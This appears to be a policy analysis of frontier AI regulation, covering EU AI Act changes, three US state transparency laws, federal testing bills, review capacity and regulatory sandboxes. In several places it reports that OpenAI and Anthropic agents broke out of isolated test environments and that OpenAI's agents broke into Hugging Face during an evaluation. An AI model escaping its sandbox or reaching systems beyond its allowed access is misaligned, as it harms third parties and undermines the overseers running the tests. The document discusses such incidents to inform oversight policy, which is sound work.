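
That October the bodies agreed to skip the final vote on drafts that had already passed a public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary". Even so, the quality management standard did not gain legal effect until 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Many of the rules were originally due to start ten weeks earlier.

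But standards were only part of the cause. The Omnibus also cites the fact that member states were late in setting up their national authorities, which was unrelated to the science of measurement. And the model rules went ahead on time without any finished European standard, because providers could use the code or propose another method. The few frontier developers can each discuss their methods with the AI Office, but thousands of businesses sell or use high-risk systems, and many of them need instructions they can follow without such discussions.

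The Commission had proposed tying the new start dates to the readiness of standards, with 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Legislators kept those dates but dropped the link to standards, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The rules can no longer start earlier if standards are ready, but a slow standards committee can't delay them again unless legislators change the law.

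The same package added a ban that began much sooner. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A general image generator is also illegal if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could write this substantive rule quickly because the harm was already visible and anyone could recognise it. Officials have no evidence as clear for judging whether a model is close to helping someone make a weapon.

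### Three American laws with one design

After the veto of SB 1047, American state legislators moved from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds their definitions, duties and enforcement nearly identical.

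| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Nearly the same group | Nearly the same group |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
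| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 | Audits from 2028 |

California's law protects employees who report dangers, according to Center Forward (2026). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but it does not specify how capable a model must be to pose such a risk. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds and describes them in its framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this as a deliberate choice to require disclosure rather than restrict capability.

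SB 53 makes the developer's promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. However, it may rewrite the framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small for large developers. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million.

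In 2026 California added two laws on independent verification, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report auditor misconduct. Both ideas respond to a weakness of audits, that the company being audited usually picks and pays the auditor. The defence in the original SB 813 was riskier, because a certificate based on today's tests could help a developer in court without making anyone else safer.

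### Should the law cover developers or models?

All these laws single out models by their training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should instead cover the few large companies at the frontier, identified, for example, by their annual spending on AI research. They count five to ten such firms in the United States.

Their best example came just before the SB 1047 veto, when OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which perform better when given more computing power while answering. The smaller model outperformed many leading models at coding, but it almost certainly would have fallen below the bill's compute threshold.

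Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and it is unclear whether the first model's compute should count. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so some computation is repeated. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a regulator could answer these questions, but expect the answers to be complicated and to differ between states. Companies would then have reason to keep a model just below the threshold, and regulators would spend their time checking compute totals.

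The break-ins during testing in 2026 strengthen the case for regulating companies, because a law about a company's conduct can cover security, staff access and internal experiments before a product reaches the market. SB 53 does a little of this by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

But a spending test can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model with a cheap new method, which was Newsom's worry in 2024, or someone who modifies a model that a large company has published. The state laws keep both gaps because they impose the heaviest duties only on developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. A rich company with efficient models can therefore avoid those duties, as can a poor company with a very large model. It would be safer to cover developers that meet either test, though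 this would burden some harmless start-ups.

Ball and Ramakrishnan still want a law before the dangers are well understood. They think its main task for now is to help the public and officials find out how large the risks are. Ball opposes licensing, so his support suggests that early laws can appeal to people who distrust stronger controls.

### Did the early laws produce new evidence?

The clearest gain from binding rules is that more companies have to answer to regulators. Voluntary testing reaches only companies that agree to it, while the Commission's August letters went to more than 30 that had stayed away from its informal talks. Britain's Parliament could not find out which developers were keeping their promises to AISI.

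The laws may also have brought incidents to officials' attention sooner. A report carried by Euronext quotes EU officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the break-ins before the news became public. This was only days before the enforcement powers began, so fear of a fine is a plausible motive, though the companies might have told the officials anyway. Compulsory reporting is still rare. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

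The public has gained much less. The companies' replies to the Commission are confidential, and California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. The most detailed public evidence of 2026, including AISI's cyber tests and METR's investigations, came from voluntary arrangements.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model uses it against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a cyber evaluation may fit neither description. The legislators wrote the list in 2025 and did not foresee the most important incidents of the following year,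 as critics of early rules would have predicted. The EU's broader duty worked better for these incidents, because officials could ask about the break-ins without having to match them to a listed category.

The EU AI Act's duties on models apply only to providers that place models on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They would probably not cover a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to American organisations. In September the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in Europe.

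### Paper compliance

One of the Act's simplest duties is to publish a summary of training content, and more than 30 companies had not done so a year after it took effect. Some may still have had time, because the Act gives providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Even so, compliance seems to be weak when a duty has no working penalty.

It is harder to tell whether developers have met the vaguer duties in substance. OpenAI and Anthropic had safety frameworks and had signed the code, yet their agents broke out of their test environments. This shows that a company can have all the required documents and still fail at something as basic as containing a dangerous test. It does not prove that either company breached its duties, since a careful company can have an accident.

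Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, with just over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe. That is enough to read reports and challenge some of them, but probably not to repeat many of the tests.

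The EU is better able than the states to contest a developer's judgement. If a company's framework accepts too much risk, the Commission can evaluate the model and demand changes. California's attorney general can mainly act on a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise, so a developer that writes a weak framework and follows it is probably safe from penalties there.

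### What early law cost

There is little public evidence on what the frontier rules have cost developers. The Omnibus states that late standards made the burden of the AI Act "heavier than expected", but this refers largely to high-risk systems. The Omnibus also softened a duty to train staff in the use of AI, which had burdened smaller firms. Neither point shows that a company the size of OpenAI or Google struggles to write a safety report.

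The Omnibus changed the dates late, entering into force six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. By then, careful companies had spent money on meeting the old date, while those that had bet on a delay had saved theirs. If legislators often change dates this late, businesses will learn to put off preparing for new rules.

But the same episode weakens the claim that early rules are nearly impossible to undo. The EU amended its law less than two years after it entered into force and before some of its main duties had taken effect. The amendments tightened parts of the law as well as weakening others.

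Bloomberg notes that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could also worsen the EU's relations with President Trump, who has accused the bloc of using its technology laws against American firms. But Britain, where testing was voluntary, had trouble with Washington as well.

### Fifty states, one template

The evidence so far mostly suggests that state laws will not create the patchwork critics fear, in which each legislature defines a frontier model differently. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as a basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing and carrying out safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and elsewhere.

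The remaining differences are still a nuisance. A developer that discovers an incident on a Monday could owe reports to New York and Illinois by Thursday but have until the Tuesday two weeks later in California. Only Illinois requires an audit. The federal government may also override some of these laws, a risk that KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) raises. Companies would then have prepared for duties that never applied.

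Defenders of early law can point out that SB 53 took effect only 15 months after the SB 1047 veto, while Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI. They also have support from people who usually prefer less regulation. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

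The similarity among the three state laws answers the patchwork complaint, but it also limits how much states can learn from one another's mistakes. Laws with the same definitions will tend to miss the same developers. The main difference is Illinois's audits, which do not begin until 2028.

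## Can a duty to be tested be the first binding rule?

The American state laws leave most testing to the developers. Congress could instead start by requiring developers to let the government test their models, and decide later what to prohibit. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed this in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 September 2025. One of the bill's stated purposes is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing".

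### What S. 2938 would require

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure the three state laws also use. The Energy Department would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over a system's code, training data and weights, along with details of how they built it. Testers would attack the system's safeguards with at least the skill of real attackers, and would use outside assessors and blind tests where feasible. Each developer would get a report on the risks the testers found.

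The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. If the department used its full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months of testing to draw on. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date partly addresses the fear that early rules become permanent, because supporters would have to win another vote to keep the programme.

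The duty to take part applies whether or not a company releases its model. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a covered training run, so a company that refused testing could be fined even if it only used the model internally. The duty would cover some of the unreleased models that worry critics of testing at release.

The bill's definitions are less careful. The programme is supposed to measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any loss of control. A system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" meets that definition, so a chatbot that ignored a word limit would arguably count. The incidents also include significant harm to "healthy labor markets", which no laboratory test can measure. Unless testers graded incidents by severity, Congress would learn very little from the statistics.

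### Taking part is enough

Some press reports made the bill sound much stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a developer could not release a model until it met safety criteria, and that the fines were for operating without government clearance. The bill contains no such criteria and requires no clearance. It forbids release by anyone who has not taken part in the programme and supplied the requested materials. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* came closer, describing compulsory testing before release.

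In the second policy sequence in the earlier table, a duty to be tested comes before any substantive limit. Suppose testers under this policy find that a new model can plan an attack on a power grid. They must tell the developer and can recommend safeguards, but a developer that has cooperated fully may release the model the next day. The government would need some other legal power to stop the release.

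Because today's tests are unreliable, it makes sense that the bill sets no pass mark. But the bill doesn't define "participate" or set a deadline for finishing a test. An energy secretary who wanted to delay a model could keep asking for more material, or argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over. A court would then have to decide whether the bill had created an approval system after all.

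The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that in about 26 minutes, so the minimum alone would not deter it. But the bill sets no maximum, and a judge could impose a much larger fine.

Reason magazine's worry about nationalisation has some basis in the text of S. 2938, which would have the department develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill would not let the department carry out these proposals.

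### Four other proposals

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report to the developer and the government at least every six months.

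The verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is ambitious because nobody can yet measure the benefits or the risk well. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the verifier's advice. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the advice, although Commerce could issue regulations requiring some corrections.

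Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. Gottheimer had complained in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the "purely voluntary nature" of the June order "lacks real teeth".

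Anthropic has also drafted a bill and shown it to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on reporting by Politico, describes a proposal under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

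Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that received S. 2938, published six principles in October without legislative text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards and wants government and outside testers to check models continuously.

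| Proposal | Who tests | Access owed | Who can stop a release | If the review is late | State laws overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department, with outside help where feasible | Code, data, weights and technical details, on request | Nobody, on the basis of a test result; release without taking part is illegal | No deadline set | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Release does not wait for a review | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
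| American AI Security Act | NSA | The model, and information on training, safety tests and release plans | Government, if the developer has not carried out NSA recommendations | Developer may release after 30 days, or 60 if extended | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Details not reported | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not reported | Certain laws, including some in California |
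| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers | Not specified | Not settled | Not settled | Not specified |

Only the American AI Security Act would routinely make a release depend on what testers found. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would allow a model to be stopped only in an emergency, which both define partly by scale, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

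The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ in who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and the developer would have to comply while it sought a hearing. The secretary could then issue a 90-day order, with written reasons, and renew it if the danger persisted. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before the model was stopped. A judge is a stronger protection against a political or mistaken order, but even a fast court could be too slow if an agent is already spreading between computers. Charlie Bullock, whose paper with Christoph Winter urged governments to prepare such powers early, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

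The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government. Emergency orders under the act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which would give developers some of the predictability that June's export controls on Anthropic lacked. Officials could still use other powers if they gave a different reason, such as protecting military secrets.

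Both bills with published texts would be slow to adapt their coverage. The energy secretary could propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938, but Congress would have to approve it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, neither agency could on its own extend the law to cover it.

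### Dates and prospects

Sources give different dates for the FRONTIER Act's introduction in Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte both give 23 July 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* gives "Tuesday", which was 21 July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, which may reflect confusion with an earlier discussion draft. The official record is the safest guide, and the published text has a print date of 22 July.

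By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.

The Democrats' victory in November makes Cantwell the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, so her principles carry weight despite their lack of detail. A testing law will also compete with bills that would restrict developers first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

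### A gate that opens by itself

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, explained in June why a deadline can undermine a review. Her *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a line-by-line markup of OpenAI's similarly titled proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*, published that month.

OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the American testing body, should evaluate the most capable models before public release once it had the necessary staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

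Khan concludes that this gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A well-staffed agency would finish its reviews and at least give the public a finding to discuss. An overloaded one would let models through unexamined, most likely when several powerful models arrived together. Khan suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload or replacing the automatic release with a limited extension for the agency.

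The American AI Security Act has a stronger gate, because developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. But it has the same weakness, since a developer could go ahead if the agency didn't finish in time. The bill allows the kind of extension Khan wants, but only once, for 30 days.

### How many reviews at once?

An invented workload shows how much capacity a deadline requires. Suppose developers make 24 covered releases a year, including major updates. That is about five each if there are five frontier developers. The average number of reviews under way is the number of releases per year multiplied by the length of each review in years:

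24 × 30/365 ≈ 2

If each review takes 60 days, the average rises to about four. Two teams that each need 30 days per model could complete about 24 reviews a year, which looks just enough.

They would be enough only if releases were evenly spaced. If releases came at random and the agency began each review immediately, it would have more than two reviews under way about 32% of the time, and more than four about 5% of the time. In practice, releases tend to cluster, as when OpenAI and Anthropic released several models on the same day in September.

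Suppose four models arrive on one day and the agency has two teams. The teams finish two reviews on day 30 and the other two on day 60. With a 30-day limit and automatic release, two of the models are released before their reviews are finished. With a 30-day extension, all four get a full review, though two wait twice as long. To finish all four within 30 days, the agency would need four teams, twice as many as its average workload over the year requires, and some of them would be idle for much of the year.

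Britain's AISI tested only about 15 models a year in its first two years, which suggests that mandatory testing would be a large job. Khan estimates that CAISI would have needed about $100 million a year under the draft House bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act, roughly ten times its reported budget. She expects the main difficulty to be hiring scarce experts, since running tests takes far less computing power than training a model. The NSA has the necessary security clearances and more specialists, but it would have to take those specialists off other work.

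If developers may release a model whenever the agency misses its review deadline, they gain by sending their documents slowly, so the review period should start only when the agency has everything it needs. But making developers wait until a late review is finished would let the agency block a model indefinitely without having to justify the decision.

S. 2938 sets no deadline for individual tests, but its timetable for the plan creates a similar problem. If developers made 24 releases a year, about 18 would come out in the roughly nine months between the start of testing and the first plan. Two teams could examine most of them, while one team could examine about half. The first recommendations to Congress might therefore be based only on the releases the department had time to test.

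### Who sees the results, and who holds the weights?

A serious objection to S. 2938 is that the testing would be classified. The developer would receive a report and Congress would receive a plan summarising the outcomes, but the department would have no duty to tell the public anything. Outside researchers therefore could not check the tests for faults, whereas independent scientists were able to check the government's acid rain figures. Supporters can fairly reply that publishing working instructions for a cyberattack would be reckless, but the department could still publish an outline of the testers' methods and what the developer changed afterwards.

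The FRONTIER Act strikes a better balance on this point. Under it, the largest developers would have to publish each verifier's report within 30 days, with sensitive parts removed, and officials could ask Commerce to review excessive redactions. The public could not use freedom of information law to get the full reports from the government.

Another danger is that if the Energy Department kept copies of model weights from every frontier developer, a single theft could expose all of them. Access to the weights is useful because testers who can alter a model may find abilities that ordinary prompts miss. But the department could get most of that benefit by working on the developer's own secure computers. S. 2938 does not require it to ask for copies in every case.

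### Who would pay?

A testing duty that OpenAI can afford could be a heavy burden for a small company. S. 2938 sets no minimum revenue, and it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A start-up that adapts a large downloadable model could therefore have to cooperate with the Energy Department to the same extent as the company that built the model. Khan warns that audits and reviews can act as a "tollbooth" for new companies just as they try to join the frontier.

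The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by adding duties in steps. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model. Annual audits would begin once a company had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and only the largest companies would need a permanent verifier. Counting spending would also cover a company with few customers but a very large research budget, which the state laws' revenue test can miss.

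The government could also pay for the tests. This would protect small developers and stop companies from choosing an evaluator by price. Taxpayers would then pay to test some very rich companies' products, though Congress could recover the cost through a fee that rises with revenue.

### Can private verifiers stay independent?

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an advocacy group for independent verification, adds that competing verifiers could improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed. These are good answers to the worry that a statute will lock in today's tests.

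They do less to address the worry about capture, in which companies come to control the people who check them. Competition can reward the verifier that finds the most problems, but a developer choosing its own verifier may prefer one that finds few. Revoking a licence usually comes after something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. This removes a reason to be careful, although few firms might accept the work without that protection.

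The bill has some safeguards of its own. Verifiers would have to show they are independent of the AI industry, and Commerce could order an extra assessment to check their findings. Congress's audit office would report on the market each year.

Khan thinks the government should consider doing the assessments itself. Private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not depend on the companies for payment, and they could work more easily with classified information. They could still favor the companies, because most people with the right skills have worked there or may want to. Khan therefore recommends rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between government and the companies.

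Control over the tests matters as well as control over the testers. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with the developers to create ways to measure dangerous progress. Khan warns that a neutral law would in effect be an industry regime if it relied on benchmarks written by industry. Officials need the companies' knowledge, but they could publish the methods, have outsiders check them and make the final choice themselves.

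### What does a month cost?

A 30-day review could delay useful products and safety improvements. The American AI Security Act would require another review after a substantial modification, so a developer that had found a serious flaw might have to wait before releasing the corrected model. A fast route for urgent repairs would solve most of this problem, provided that companies couldn't use it to add new abilities without a full review.

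The delay need not be a full month. Developers already test their models for weeks before release, and officials could test at the same time if they had access early enough. When that isn't possible, the delay is a real drawback, but it is easier to accept for a model that can attack a hospital's network than for a slightly better writing assistant. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act avoid most of the delay because neither requires a favourable result before a model is released, but they also give the public less protection from a danger that testers have found but that does not yet count as an emergency.

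### When federal law replaces state law

Congress could weaken existing protection while it builds the new system. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June discussion draft, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Representative Chip Roy, a Republican, also opposed overriding state law, calling it a "non-starter".

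The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but dropped the three-year limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

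There is a reasonable case for the exchange, since developers would have one set of deadlines and residents of every state would benefit from annual audits like those in Illinois's law. But the July bill would do less for whistleblowers than the June draft would have. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. It would let members of the public report serious incidents confidentially, but that covers only part of what an employee might see. California's protection against retaliation would probably survive, because it falls outside the listed subjects.

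The timing is a more serious problem. Khan warned that OpenAI's blueprint could override working state laws before the federal replacement was ready, and the FRONTIER Act has the same fault. Its override would take effect on enactment because the bill sets no later date. Large developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework or hire an auditor until a year later, and Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. Licensed verifiers might take about 18 months to become compulsory, even if Commerce met its deadlines and approved one immediately. A court might read the bill's ban on "new" state obligations as leaving existing laws in force, but its sponsors evidently do not intend that.

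Congress could close the gap by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. S. 2938 avoids the gap because it leaves state law in place. Under the bill, developers would have to comply with both state and federal rules, but California could continue enforcing its law if the Energy Department's testing programme started late.

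## What can pilots and monitoring show that tests cannot?

Mandatory testing would show officials what a model can do when testers ask it. They would still have to observe the model in use to learn what millions of people ask it to do, how often it goes wrong in ordinary work, and whether hospitals and banks notice when it does.

A pilot can be a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms test products under adapted rules for a limited time. It can also be a limited release, in which the developer chooses the first users and sets the terms. Monitoring begins once a product is in general use and relies largely on incident reports.

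| Method | What people can observe | Who sees it | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | One product with a small number of real customers | The firm and its regulator | Rare harms, and harm to people outside the trial |
| Limited release | What selected users do with the model | The developer and, in part, the users | Misuse by people the developer would never have selected |
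| Monitoring | Harms and near misses across all uses | The developer first, then officials if the law requires reports | Slow harms, and harms that nobody connects with AI |

Suppose a model causes serious harm in one session in a million. A pilot of 10,000 sessions has only about a 1% chance of revealing even one case. If the public runs 100 million sessions a week, there will be about 100 cases a week. So pilots are good at finding common faults, and monitoring can find rare ones, but only after they have occurred.

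### What the first sandbox achieved

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. A start-up with a new payment app, for example, could try it on a limited number of customers under a restricted authorisation. An FCA case officer helped design the test and explained the rules. After six months, the firm submitted a report. Other governments soon copied the idea. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, count 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

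According to CMS Law-Now, the FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants, and 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first round were heading for a wider launch. But the FCA chose firms with genuinely new products and well-developed plans, so many of them might have succeeded anyway.

*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this problem in two ways. Firms had entered the sandbox in five groups between 2016 and 2019, so the paper compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA would accept later. It also matched participants with outsiders of similar age, industry and location. In both comparisons, participants raised about 15% more capital after entering, or roughly $700,000. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports better survival rates and more patents.

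Hellmann and colleagues also found that sandbox participants did better than similar outsiders, but the participants did no better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that they did better than outsiders more because the FCA picked strong firms than because the sandbox helped them. However, the funding comparison covers only 38 participants and 38 outsiders, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

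Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. Cornelli and colleagues found that most of the extra funding came in the first six months after firms entered the sandbox, and they found no statistically significant effect a year after entry. Hellmann and colleagues followed firms for up to three years. Neither team could assign firms to the sandbox at random, so hidden differences between firms may have affected both results.

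Both teams mostly measured business success, which is the bigger limitation for AI policy. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability, so their results don't show whether the sandbox kept dangerous products off the market. They also concluded from the quick rise in funding that investors treated acceptance as a certificate of quality. An AI developer could gain a similar reputation by joining a sandbox, even if nobody knew whether its model was safe.

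### Sandboxes for AI

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The law firm CMS explains that companies can develop, train and test systems there under supervision, sometimes in real conditions. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office run an EU-wide sandbox that gives smaller companies priority. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* notes that provisions on real-world testing and sandbox access already applied from August 2026, so some companies may have a right of access before their country has a sandbox.

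Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked for views in *AI Growth Lab* (2025) on a more powerful sandbox, in which officials could modify rules that hold back AI products. The law firm RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* points out that existing British sandboxes often cannot override a statute, which makes them less useful for riskier products. Each pilot in the proposed sandbox would have a time limit and its own licence. According to Wiggin, another law firm, the government intends to bar pilots from changing some protections, including those for safety, consumers and fundamental rights.

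The lab that the government launched in June 2026 is much milder. The Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* describes an advisory service that leaves every legal requirement in place. It also says that taking part is not regulatory approval, which should make it harder for firms to present participation as a certificate. But if no rule changes during the trial, officials can learn where firms find the law confusing, but not what would happen under a different law. In June, Narayan was still describing the full lab as a plan. In July, the Department for Business and Trade promised new sandbox powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill, for uses such as autonomous ships, in *UK to become world’s fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up*.

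The *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Ted Cruz proposed in the US Congress in 2025, would allow far longer exemptions. The White House science office would waive or modify federal rules for AI companies for two years and could renew each waiver four times, according to Digital Policy Alert. A waiver could therefore last ten years, 20 times as long as an FCA trial. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* says the bill has safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety. Critics doubt that the bill's main purpose is to experiment. NCLC, a consumer law group, joined a letter against it, and the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls it a mechanism for "broad federal deregulation".

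The length of the waivers supports the critics, because a ten-year trial is hard to distinguish from a repeal. By June 2026 the bill had no co-sponsors and had not moved since its introduction, according to AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*. The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act proposed something more modest, a federal testbed where public and private laboratories would evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The testbed would produce more test results, but it would not show how customers use a product.

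### Can a trial contain a frontier model?

When a payment app fails in an FCA trial, it mostly hurts the limited group of customers who signed up, and the FCA can require the firm to have a plan for compensating them. A frontier model can hurt people who have nothing to do with the trial. One participant could use it to attack a company on another continent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test that was supposed to be isolated. If the developer has published the model's weights, officials cannot end the trial.

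Sandboxes also usually work by relaxing rules, and neither Britain nor the US federal government has many binding rules on frontier models to relax. To learn about such a model's risks, officials would have to impose new duties on developers, such as providing access to the model and its usage records, and the sandbox would then in effect be a testing law.

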